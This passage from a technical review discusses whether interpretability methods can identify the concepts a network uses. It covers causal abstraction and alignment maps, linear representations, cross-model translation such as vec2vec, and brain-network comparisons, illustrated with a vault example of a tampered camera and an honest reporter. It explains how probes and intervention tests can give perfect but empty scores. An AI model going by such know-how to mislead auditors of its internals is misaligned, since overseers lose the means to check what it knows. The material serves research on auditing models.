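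Interventions can distinguish System A from System B even if both coins are fair. If someone tampers with the camera and leaves the diamond alone, only x changes in System A, but both x and z change in System B. Researchers who know that each intervention changes only one fact can then prefer the system in which only one variable changes. The choice of intervention matters, because removing the diamond changes only one variable in either system (y in A, z in B) and so doesn't distinguish them.

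*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) combines class labels with sparsity, a preference for models in which each class affects few concepts. Its example uses labelled pictures of sea animals. Sharks are associated with the concepts "predator" and "sleek body", and turtles with "shell". Comparing the two classes separates the concepts found only in sharks from the rest, but doesn't separate "predator" from "sleek body". That would require more classes, such as a sleek fish that eats plants.

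The theory guarantees that every class-dependent concept can be recovered if each one has a suitable group of classes and some technical assumptions hold. Exactly one class in the group must involve the concept, and the other classes must together involve all the remaining class-dependent concepts. The recovered concepts may be in a different order, and each may be recoded separately. If only some concepts have such a group, the theory still gives guarantees for part of the model, which is useful because real data are unlikely to meet the condition for every concept.

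These guarantees assume that the observations determine the latent variables, which isn't true of the guard's picture. They are therefore more relevant to researchers who observe the predictor's activations, provided that those activations contain the information the picture lacks. The recovered variables are also unlabeled, so someone still has to decide which one represents the diamond.

### When language models must agree up to a linear map

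Language models are more constrained than the disentanglement theorem might suggest, because of how they produce their predictions. For each context c, a typical model computes a final activation f(c) with d entries. It also has a learned output vector g(t) for each token t. The probability that t comes next is

P(t | c) = exp(f(c) · g(t)) / Σₛ exp(f(c) · g(s))

where the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and s runs over all tokens.

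Suppose a second model with final activations f′ and output vectors g′ gives exactly the same probabilities in every context. Choose a reference token t₀. The logarithm of P(t | c)/P(t₀ | c) must be the same in both models, so

f(c) · [g(t) − g(t₀)] = f′(c) · [g′(t) − g′(t₀)]

Now suppose the first model has d tokens whose difference vectors g(t) − g(t₀) are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Make these vectors the columns of a matrix L, and make the second model's vectors for the same tokens the columns of L′. Then Lᵀf(c) = L′ᵀf′(c), where ᵀ turns columns into rows. Since L is invertible,

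f(c) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ f′(c)

The same matrix works for every context, so the first model's final activations are a linear function of the second's. If the second model also satisfies the condition, a linear map exists in the other direction too.

This result rules out the vault's XOR recoding. If two models gave identical probabilities and both met the condition, one could not end with (x, y) as its final activation and the other with (x, z), because z is not a weighted sum of x and y. If a linear probe can read a concept from one model's final activations, another linear probe can read it from the other's. But the result does not identify which directions stand for concepts, and it does not apply to earlier layers. Zheng and colleagues mention other work that assumes concepts are linearly related and also recovers them only up to a linear transformation.

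The result also requires the probabilities to be exactly equal, which separately trained models never achieve. Suppose the first model's final vector is (x, y) and the second's is (x, z). Of three possible tokens, both models give the first a score of 0 and the second a score of x, but the third gets 0.001y from the first model and 0.001z from the second. Both models meet the condition, and their probabilities for each token differ by at most 0.00025. Yet a linear probe can detect whether the diamond is present using the first model's vector but not the second's.

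The two models can differ so much because the second entry of each activation hardly affects the output. Recovering it from the scores means dividing by 0.001, which turns a score difference of 0.001 into an activation difference of 1. Rare tokens cause a similar problem, because probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion are almost equal but the corresponding scores differ by about 7. A guarantee for nearly equal models would therefore require that their scores are close, not just their probabilities, and that every direction in the activations substantially affects the scores. Training does little to determine how a model represents a fact that barely affects its predictions.

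## How flexible may the translation map be?

Anyone searching for a translation has to decide beforehand which kinds of function to consider. If the range is too narrow, the search will miss information that the system has, and if it is too wide, the search will find a translation whatever the system contains.

In the vault example, no linear probe can read y (diamond present) from System B, which stores x (tampering) and z (picture shows a diamond). The probe would need a score ax + bz + c that is positive when the diamond is present and negative when it is gone. The diamond is present when (x, z) is (0, 1) or (1, 0), so b + c and a + c must both be positive, which makes their sum, a + b + 2c, positive. The diamond is gone when (x, z) is (0, 0) or (1, 1), so c and a + b + c must both be negative, but their sum is also a + b + 2c, which cannot be both positive and negative.

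A lookup table with one entry per state can recover y, but it can just as easily recover any other yes-or-no property of the four states, including ones that play no part in how B works. In a large network, almost every input produces a different activation, so a flexible enough probe can recover anything that depends on the input.

Whether a causal intervention succeeds also depends on which functions are allowed as the translation map, even though interventions test whether the network uses a value and not just whether someone can compute it from the network's activations.

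### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a way to state precisely what it means for a network to carry out a particular algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) defines it in several steps.

An algorithm is a set of named variables, each computed from earlier ones by a fixed rule. In the vault example, the algorithm computes x and y from the situation, then the picture as x XOR y. The network is System B, which stores (x, z) and shows a diamond whenever z is above one half.

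An alignment map φ connects the two. This reversible function turns a layer's activation into a new list of entries of the same length. Each of the algorithm's variables corresponds to its own group of entries, and some entries may be left over.

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. In the algorithm, the experimenter runs the base input but gives one variable, V, the value it would have had on the source input. In the network, the experimenter does the same through φ:

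h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with the entries for V copied from φ(h_source))

The later layers then run on h′. Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of test cases in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

Suppose the base is an honest camera with the diamond present, the source is a tampered camera with an empty vault, and V is y. The algorithm keeps x = 0 and changes y to 0, so the picture should show an empty vault. B stores the base as (0, 1) and the source as (1, 1). If the experimenter copies B's second entry from the source into the base, nothing changes, because both entries are 1, and the picture still shows a diamond. If φ first rewrites (x, z) as (x, x XOR z), the two states become (0, 1) and (1, 0). Copying the second entry now gives (0, 0). φ⁻¹ maps this to (0, 0), and the picture shows an empty vault.

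There are sixteen pairs of base and source:

| Alignment map | Pairs with the correct output |
|---|---|
| None (copy B's second entry) | 8 |
| Best rotation of (x, z) | 10 |
| XOR recoding | 16 |

For a real network, researchers usually train φ. Distributed alignment search adjusts φ by gradient descent until the interventions give the outputs that the algorithm predicts. The standard version allows only linear maps that preserve lengths and angles. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama handles cyclic concepts, uses the method to find a small set of perpendicular directions for each variable.

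### A map from any network to any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues prove that without a limit on φ the test is empty. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be counted off in a list, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one entry to spare in each layer.
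- The network solves the task.

Given these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the same task has an alignment map with 100% accuracy, as long as the swapped values come from possible inputs. The second assumption is plausible for language models, which usually use the transformer architecture. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if rounding is ignored, transformers almost surely satisfy it before training. The third can fail because some models can't produce every token in their vocabulary.

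The vault example illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose the four situations are numbered 1 to 4, and φ writes the number into two entries, one assigned to y and one spare. Real situations produce only (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). Either entry identifies the whole situation, so the first determines y. Copying the first entry from situation 3 into situation 2 gives (3, 2), which no real situation produces, so whoever builds φ can choose which activation it stands for. They choose one that leads the network to the output the algorithm requires. There are twelve such mixed pairs, and together they form a lookup table of the algorithm's answers.

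The general proof works the same way. There are more real numbers than possible inputs, so a single entry can identify an entire activation. φ carries out the algorithm, so we learn almost nothing about the network from the perfect score.

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle had already raised this problem, arguing that claims about which computation a system performs become trivial if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed. Many hoped stricter causal requirements would block the argument. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) regard the new theorem as a stronger version of the argument, because it applies even when the system has to respond correctly to interventions.

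Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss what a network encodes non-linearly, but if they allow any map, they have no principled way to trade its accuracy against its complexity. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

### Perfect scores in untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues tried to train such maps, because a proof that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it. They compared no recoding, linear maps, and non-linear maps built from reversible neural networks.

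In the hierarchical equality task, a small network receives two pairs of items and decides whether both pairs match or neither does. One candidate algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. With linear maps, its accuracy fell sharply in the network's third layer, which suggests that the results for each pair are easier to find in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so this apparent evidence about location disappeared. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy in the best of five runs even when the network's weights were random.

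The second task, indirect object identification, uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the person named first or second is giving. Sutter and colleagues looked for this variable in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy in models with random weights, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that the network solves the task.

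The results during training are more informative. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. A non-linear map with eight layers was almost perfect throughout, so its accuracy did not distinguish the trained model from the untrained one. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. Training evidently changes the network in a way that makes simple maps more accurate. However, the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even they may have learned part of the task.

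### Several explanations for one network

Even without such powerful maps, several explanations can meet the usual criteria. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on Boolean functions, which are rules like XOR with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. The networks were small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. Each explanation consisted of a circuit of logic gates and the part of the network that was supposed to implement it. They found that several incompatible circuits fitted the same network, and that one circuit could fit different parts of it.

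*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a network can have several valid alignment maps to the same algorithm, so choosing the algorithm beforehand doesn't remove the ambiguity. High intervention accuracy therefore supports one explanation over another only if someone has tested both.

### Are concepts encoded linearly?

The simplest reply to the dilemma is to allow only linear maps. This is reasonable if networks encode concepts linearly, which is the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks encode every feature as a direction, from a weak version, that they encode some features this way. A counterexample can refute the strong version, but the weak version is so loose that hardly anything could refute it.

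There are reasons to expect linear encoding. Much of a network's computation consists of weighted sums, which can use a concept easily if it lies along a direction. Many networks also rescale their activations between layers, which changes their length but largely preserves their direction. The evidence is mixed, though. Early word vectors called GloVe solved 75% of analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen" in one test, but under 30% in a larger one. Lee and colleagues collect later results of several kinds:

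| Encoding | Example | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Sentiment of film reviews | GPT-2 small, Pythia |
| Circle | Days of the week, months | GPT-2 small, Mistral 7B |
| Spiral | Numbers in two-digit addition | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3 8B |
| Concentric layers | Position in a sequence | Small recurrent networks |
| No linear encoding found | Rarely mentioned relations, such as company and chief executive | GPT-J, OLMo 7B |

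*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the strong version is almost certainly false for transformers, but that directions approximate some concepts well enough to be useful.

Linear alignment maps can handle the circles, because a circle lies in a plane and a linear map can assign the whole plane to one variable. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable requires a non-linear map. The concentric layers are an exception, but they come from small networks trained to repeat sequences, where an activation's direction encodes a symbol and its size encodes the symbol's position.

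"Linear" can also mean different things. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the claim that an activation is a sum of feature directions from the claim that a weighted sum can read each feature back out. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) adds that a claim is incomplete until it specifies which recodings count as the same representation. Suppose a concept shifts activations by (1, 1), and a probe with weights (1, 1) detects it. Now double the first entry of every activation. The shift becomes (2, 1), but the probe needs weights (½, 1) to give the same scores. The two vectors were identical and are now about 37° apart, although the concept has not changed. Changes of this kind inside a transformer's attention mechanism can leave every output unchanged, so the angles between vectors there are not determined by what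 the model computes.

*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) studies how linear encoding develops during training. It measures whether a concept changes activations in the same direction in different contexts. In the diamond example, the activation for a full vault minus the activation for an empty one gives one difference with an honest camera and another with a tampered one. The cosine of the angle between these two differences is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they are opposite. In System A the cosine is 1. In System B the differences are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the cosine is −1, and a linear probe trained on honest days would be wrong on every day of tampering.

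A network could also fall in between. If it stores y with strength a and z with strength b along perpendicular directions, the cosine is

(a² − b²) / (a² + b²)

which is 0.6 when a is twice b. For a simplified linear network, Yang and colleagues show that the cosine ends up at

(1 − √(νᵢνₜ)) / (1 + √(νᵢνₜ))

where νᵢ and νₜ measure how strong the XOR pattern is relative to the concept itself, in the inputs and in the training targets. It reaches 1 only if the pattern is missing from one of them. A predictor that both receives and predicts pictures from the vault's camera would have a strong XOR pattern in both, because the pictures show z. If the formula carried over to such a predictor, the cosine would be close to −1. Linear maps would then fail on exactly the kind of fact that an honest reporter needs to convey.

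### Complexity and generalisation

Another reply is to allow non-linear maps but penalise their complexity. This would at least exclude the map in the proof, whose lookup table needs n² − n entries for a single variable and n inputs, or 999,000 for a thousand inputs. The XOR recoding, by contrast, stays the same size however many pictures it handles. In less extreme cases, nobody knows how much extra accuracy justifies how much extra complexity, and probe researchers have argued about this for years without settling it. As with reporters, a penalty on complexity can also favour the wrong concept.

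A third reply is that a genuine translation should work on cases unlike those used to find it. Sutter and colleagues tested this by training a map on sentences with one set of names and testing it on sentences with another, and accuracy was low. But the perfect scores in untrained models also came from sentences the map had not been trained on, so the usual precaution of testing on new examples is too weak. The new examples have to differ in some respect that the map could have memorised, as days with tampering differ from days without it in the vault example.

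Geiger and colleagues judge an explanation mainly by whether it generalises. Suppose a child sees two shapes and two facial expressions, and can tell whether the pairs agree, meaning that both match or neither does. If the child really compares two judgements of sameness, they should be able to do the same with arrows pointing up or down. Geiger and colleagues also cite work by Huang and colleagues, in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would behave on variants of a task. They are partly reassured, too, by the difficulty of learning non-linear maps. But in the equality task, only one of the three algorithms showed this difficulty. It copies the first item, and it stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The non-linear maps for the other two were easy enough to learn.

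### Which interventions should count?

The choice of map also determines what counts as an intervention on a concept. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with two circuits for the equality task. The first computes whether each pair matches, then compares the two answers. The second computes whether the first pair matches and, separately, the final answer. These circuits are related in the same way as Systems A and B, because the second stores a comparison in place of one of the facts. Changing "the first pair matches" means setting one variable in either circuit, but in the second it also means replacing the rule that computes the other variable.

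Most people would hesitate to say that the second circuit carries out the first one's algorithm. One could exclude such cases by allowing only simple interventions, such as setting a group of entries to fixed values. Geiger and colleagues don't make this a requirement for implementing an algorithm, since the complicated interventions still give perfect control over the output. They hold that an implementation can be genuine without explaining much, and that the right restrictions depend on what someone wants to predict. This position is coherent, but it doesn't give a general rule to an auditor who wants to know what a network represents.

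*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three safeguards. Researchers can require separate groups of entries for separate variables, penalise maps that ignore real causal influences, and intervene on several variables at once to expose interactions that single changes would miss. None of these excludes every contrived map. Researchers also need to check the network's later behaviour. In *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, Sun (2026) tried to change the colour of an object by acting only on a vision network's activations. A random rotation could beat a properly fitted operation on one geometric score, even though the rotation ruined the network's later behaviour.

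If researchers already know which block of entries corresponds to which concept, they can rely on the theorem of Zaghw and colleagues about which recodings are safe. The theorem doesn't guarantee that recodings that mix blocks are safe, but some are. For example, if a concept is x₁ XOR x₂, replacing x₁ with x₁ XOR x₃ and x₂ with x₂ XOR x₃ does no harm, because x₃ cancels out when the two new variables are combined by XOR.

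Zaghw and colleagues also tested recodings within blocks on artificial data, using autoencoders, networks that compress their input and rebuild it. They trained a reference model and ten others, and kept the four of those ten that rebuilt the data accurately. They then changed one concept in the reference model and transferred the change to each of the four, using a separate linear map for each block. The error after the change was at most 0.012 on a normalised scale, compared with about 0.008 for ordinary reconstruction. However, the design of the autoencoders matched the process that generated the data, and labelled examples showed which block held which concept. Researchers would first have to find the blocks in a trained language model, and the theorem gives no method for doing that.

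## Do separately trained models arrive at the same concepts?

The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that separately trained models will develop similar concepts. If they do, a translation developed for one model should work for others with little change. Researchers have tested the hypothesis mainly by mapping one model's activations onto another's, or by comparing which inputs each model treats as similar.

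### Matching two systems from the inside

Cognitive scientists asked the same question about people. In *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, Goldstone and Rogosky (2002) imagined Joan and John, who both have a concept of a mushroom but believe different things about mushrooms. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had argued that similarity can't explain how two people share a concept, because measuring similarity already requires them to have some identical beliefs. Goldstone and Rogosky replied with an algorithm, ABSURDIST, that matches concepts using only the distances between concepts within each person's system.

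ABSURDIST gives every possible pair, a concept q from one system and x from the other, a strength C(q, x) between 0 and 1. The strengths all start near 0.5. The support for a pair is

R(q, x) = Σ exp(−|D(q, r) − D(x, y)|) C(r, y) / (N − 1)

where D is the distance within a system, the sum covers all other concepts r and y, and N is the size of the smaller system. The pair gains support if q is as far from r as x is from y, especially if r and y already look like a match. Rival pairs that include q or x weaken it.

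In simulations, the second system was a noisy copy of the first. With 0.3% noise, ABSURDIST matched every concept correctly in under half of the runs with three concepts, 74% of those with five and 92% of those with fifteen. Extra concepts help because they make each concept's position more distinctive. But doubling the noise cut the success rate for fifteen concepts to 17%.

### Stitching and anchors

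Researchers can test whether two neural networks' internal representations match by feeding one network's representations into the other. In model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015, they connect the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trainable layer, usually linear. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak measured how much this increases the error of the network that supplies the late layers. The increase was at most 3% for image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, and at most 5% when one network had learned from labels and the other without them. Early layers from an untrained network did much worse, so the stitching layer wasn't simply learning the task.

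However, stitching can succeed for the wrong reason. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that it sometimes works even when the borrowed layers come from much deeper in their network than the layers they replace. They suspect that the stitching layer finds a different input that happens to produce the right output. In the vault example, suppose the late layers of System A compute the picture as x XOR y, and an experimenter feeds them System B's (x, z) through a linear layer. That layer can write 0 in place of x and z in place of y. The picture is always right, since 0 XOR z = z, but the y entry, which stood for the diamond, now holds the picture.

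Relative representations, which Moschella and colleagues introduced in 2022, need no trained layer. The researcher chooses anchor inputs a₁, …, aₖ and describes any input s by its similarity to each of them:

r(s) = [sim(E(s), E(a₁)), …, sim(E(s), E(aₖ))]

where E(s) is the model's vector for s. Rotating all of a model's vectors leaves these similarities unchanged, so two models with the same geometry give the same description. The method still requires anchors that both models have processed.

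### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) collected results suggesting that separately trained models form similar representations, including an English encoder that worked with a French decoder. They proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. To measure how similar two models were, they found each input's k nearest neighbours in both models and calculated the average share of neighbours that the two lists had in common. When they compared a vision model with a language model, they gave the vision model a picture and the language model its caption.

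Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones were more similar to one another. Better language models were also more similar to vision models, but the similarity score reached only 0.16. In a set of 1,024 pairs, this means that a language model and a vision model shared, on average, fewer than two of ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 neighbours by chance.

Huh and colleagues suggest that models converge because few representations suit many tasks, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove that convergence occurs in an idealised world. There, a model that learns which observations occur together ends up with similarities equal, up to a constant, to

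log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

If every observation corresponds to exactly one event, pictures and words lead to the same values. The vault's camera doesn't meet this condition, because each picture fits two situations. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover observations that lose information.

Later studies disagree about how much models converge. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that wide models and searches over many layers produce high similarity scores even for unrelated data. They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores for randomly shuffled pairs. They then measured how a language model's ability correlates with its similarity to vision models. With centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all pairwise similarities at once, the correction reduced this correlation from 0.86 to 0.45.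 With neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on overall geometry.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt that even nearest neighbours match closely across vision and language models. A vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, but only 0.8% among 15 million. In a larger collection, a car's nearest neighbour in the vision model might be a car in the same pose, while in the language model it might be a caption about the same make of car. Overlap held steady only when the number of neighbours compared grew with the collection, which suggests that the models' representations of pictures and text share broad categories but little fine detail. Models of the same kind agreed much better. Six language models ranked similarities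 within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues for a broader convergence. It compared minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs, and found that the trees also grew more alike in more capable models. The trend flattened when the links also had to match in length. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that about 88% of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the trees add little to the earlier measure.

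Shi and colleagues also question the correction for shuffled pairs. In one family of language models, the correction changed a trend from 0.68 to −0.85 when they compared the best-matching layers, but it did not change the trend's sign when they compared fixed layers. Whether overall geometry converges is therefore still an open question.

### Translating without pairs

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) went beyond measuring similarity between models and built a method, vec2vec, that translates one model's text embeddings into another's. A text embedding is a single vector that summarises a whole passage. Vec2vec receives embeddings from both models but no matching pairs, because the two collections come from different passages.

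Each model has an input adapter that leads into a shared latent space and an output adapter that leads back out. To translate from model 1 to model 2, vec2vec applies model 1's input adapter, a network common to both models, and model 2's output adapter. Call this function F₁ and the reverse translation F₂. Training combines four objectives:

- Adversarial loss: other networks learn to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, while the translator learns to fool them. A similar contest makes the two models' embeddings indistinguishable in the shared space.
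- Reconstruction loss: an embedding that enters the shared space and returns to its own model should come back unchanged.
- Cycle-consistency loss: an embedding translated to the other model and back should also come back unchanged, so training penalises ‖F₂(F₁(u)) − u‖².
- Vector space preservation: translation should keep the similarities between pairs of embeddings.

Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on two sets of a million short passages from a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers. They then compared each translated embedding with 8,192 real ones and checked how often the nearest came from the same passage. Three of the models, GTE, E5 and Stella, are based on a language model called BERT, while GTR is based on T5 and Granite on RoBERTa.

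| Translation | No translation | vec2vec | mini-vec2vec | vec2vec on medical records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite to GTR | 0% | 99% | 99% | 60% |
| GTE to GTR | 0% | 91% | 98% | 12% |
| E5 to GTR | 0% | 82% | 96% | 1% |

Average cosine similarity between translated and real embeddings reached 0.92, but this measure can be misleading. From GTE to GTR, vec2vec scored 0.75 and matched 91% of passages correctly, while a standard matching method scored 0.70 and matched none. Vec2vec's training includes a cycle-consistency loss, a loss that preserves similarities and an adversarial loss in the shared space. Removing any one of these reduced its accuracy on this pair to zero.

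### The linear version

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced the adversarial training with a much simpler procedure:

1. Centre both collections of embeddings and scale every embedding to length one.
2. Divide each collection into 20 clusters and compute each cluster's centroid, the average of its members.
3. Compute the similarity S between every two centroids in the same collection. Then search for the matching π that maximises Σᵢⱼ Sᴬ(i, j) Sᴮ(π(i), π(j)). This is essentially ABSURDIST's problem.
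4. Use the matched centroids as anchors, and describe every embedding by its similarity to them. Single runs are unreliable, so repeat the clustering and matching 30 times and join the descriptions.
5. Pair each embedding in the first collection with the average of the 50 in the second whose descriptions are most similar. Fit the rotation, possibly with a reflection, that best maps one side of the pairs to the other.
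6. Rotate the first collection, find each embedding's nearest neighbours in the second, fit a new rotation and average it with the old one. Repeat this 50 to 100 times, then make one last correction with 500 clusters.

The procedure takes under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, compared with one to seven days on a graphics processor for vec2vec. It correctly matches at least 96% of passages for every pair of text models Dar tested.

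This is good evidence that the spaces have similar shapes, because Dar fitted a near-rotation without any true pairs, so the map could not have memorised which embeddings belong together. A flexible enough map can create a match by itself, as with the perfect scores in untrained networks.

### Why are the spaces similar?

Some of the similarity comes from shared backbones. The three models built on BERT match almost perfectly without translation. There is no reason to expect networks with unrelated starting weights to use the same axes, so these pairs are weak evidence of convergence. The pairs with different backbones are better evidence, but all of those models are transformers trained on human text.

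Architecture alone can produce high scores on some similarity measures. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones, so a high CKA is weak evidence of shared learning. Architecture alone doesn't explain the stitching results, because untrained layers failed that test.

Shared data may explain much of the rest. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared four language models. Concepts on related topics clustered reliably in three of them, but synonyms with dissimilar spellings clustered reliably in only one. This suggests the models mostly learned which words occur together, though the study doesn't settle this. The medical records in the table are also evidence against a universal geometry, since vec2vec's accuracy on them fell to between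 1% and 60% for models with different backbones. The drop may be partly because the records resemble one another, which makes the right one harder to identify.

The best test of whether models converge because they learn the structure of the world would use models whose training data have nothing else in common. Vision and language models come closest, and they seem to share mainly broad categories. Similarly, vec2vec reached at most 35% accuracy when translating into the space of CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, and at most 72% in the other direction. Even pictures and captions are not fully independent, because both reflect what people chose to record. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects for related reasons to inferring a single underlying reality from convergence between models.

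### Matching shapes, mismatched concepts

Finding the right passage among thousands of mostly unrelated ones doesn't require a precise translation. A translated embedding with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the real one has 36% of its squared length perpendicular to it, so the translation could easily lose a detail such as the word "not". A rotation between two spaces also doesn't identify which directions stand for concepts, so some researchers train crosscoders to find features that two models share.

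A perfect geometric match can also be wrong. In the earlier version of the vault where the diamond is present half the time and tampering is rare, the states of Systems A and B form the same four points with the same frequencies. Copying A's values into B satisfies all of vec2vec's objectives, but it translates "diamond present" as "picture shows a diamond", which is wrong whenever there is tampering. The only other map that preserves both distances and frequencies copies the values but flips the second one, and it fails on every day without tampering. The correct translation changes some of the distances, so a method that preserves them would rule it out.

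The two maps fit equally well because the points have a mirror symmetry. Dar assumes that the similarities between clusters allow only one matching, which seems to hold for most text models. With GTE and GTR, the procedure often settled on a worse solution until Dar used 30 clusters instead of 20. ABSURDIST can separate two concepts that have the same set of distances to the others, but only if relations elsewhere in the system distinguish them.

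Known pairs can break it too. In ABSURDIST, giving one correct pair a high initial strength improved the matching of other concepts. In the vault example, though, a known pair would expose the error in copying A's values only if it came from a day of tampering, and the same is true of labels.

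## What do comparisons between networks and brains show?

Brains are a harder test than other networks of whether different systems arrive at the same concepts, because brains and networks differ in both architecture and training. Brains are also harder to measure. Researchers can read every activation in a network, but they can record only part of a brain's activity, and with noise. Electrodes detect the firing of single neurons or small groups, usually in animals. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels, each containing a great many neurons. EEG and MEG use sensors outside the head to detect the brain's electrical and magnetic signals.

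In a typical experiment, people or monkeys look at pictures while researchers record from their visual cortex. The researchers then give the same pictures to a network and compare the two sets of responses.

### Encoding models

An encoding model predicts the recordings from the network's activations. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, used the standard version to compare more than 600 vision models. If z(s) is the activation at one layer for picture s, the predicted response of a brain region is

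ŷ(s) = Wz(s) + b

Ridge regression chooses W and b to minimise

Σₛ ‖y(s) − ŷ(s)‖² + α‖W‖²

where y(s) is the recorded response and α penalises large weights. The researchers then predict the responses to new pictures and correlate these predictions with the recordings. Because the brain's response to one picture varies from viewing to viewing, even a perfect model couldn't reach a correlation of 1. Researchers therefore estimate the highest correlation the noise allows, called the noise ceiling, and scale the score by it. For example, a correlation of 0.4 with a ceiling of 0.5 becomes 0.8.

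An encoding model is essentially a linear probe that predicts the activity of a neuron or voxel instead of a human label, so a high score doesn't show that the network uses the information either. The score also measures only how well the network predicts the brain, not how well the brain predicts the network. Suppose a brain region stores only z, whether a picture shows a diamond, while a network stores x, y and z. The regression predicts the region perfectly by giving x and y zero weight, but the region could not predict x or y.

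The best-known ranking of models by their similarity to brains is Brain-Score, which combines 51 measures of brain activity and behaviour, according to *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024). Gokce and colleagues tested their models on eight datasets from monkeys and humans. Training a model on more pictures raised its score at first, but scores levelled off for every type of recording. Architecture mattered mainly when training data were scarce. The largest gains came from using more brain data to fit the regression, so a score reflects the size of the experiment as well as the quality of the model.

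### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008, compares a network with a brain without fitting a map between them. The researcher measures how different the brain's responses are to each pair of pictures, puts these distances in a table, makes the same kind of table from the network's responses, and correlates the two tables.

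As a small example, suppose a brain region has one unit that responds to living things and one that responds to large things. A network has two units, u and v, whose values are the brain's rotated by 45°:

u = (living + large)/√2 and v = (large − living)/√2

| Picture | Living | Large | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pebble | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mouse | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Boulder | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
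| Elephant | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

In both systems, the pebble is 1.41 from the elephant, the mouse is 1.41 from the boulder, and the other four distances are 1. The tables are identical, so the score is a perfect 1. But u has the same value for the mouse and the boulder, and each of the network's units correlates equally strongly (0.71, ignoring sign) with "living" and "large". No single unit in the network matches either unit in the brain. A linear probe could recover "living" as (u − v)/√2, but the RSA score does not identify that direction.

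RSA can also give a low score to two systems that hold the same information. If the brain's response to size were twice as strong, the score would fall to about 0.65, but a linear regression could still predict each system perfectly from the other. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) lists unequal scaling and duplicated features among the things that affect both RSA and CKA.

The example uses straight-line distances, which rotation doesn't change. Many studies, including *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026), instead use one minus the correlation between two response patterns, and a rotation can change that value.

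### Aligning one brain with another

Voxels in the same position in two people's brains don't necessarily respond to the same things. Functional alignment therefore matches brains by their responses instead of their anatomy. In hyperalignment, which Haxby and colleagues introduced in 2011, several people see the same pictures or film, so the researcher knows which responses belong together. If the rows of Z₁ and Z₂ are two people's responses to the same series of pictures, the researcher looks for the rotation R, possibly with a reflection, that minimises

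‖Z₁R − Z₂‖²

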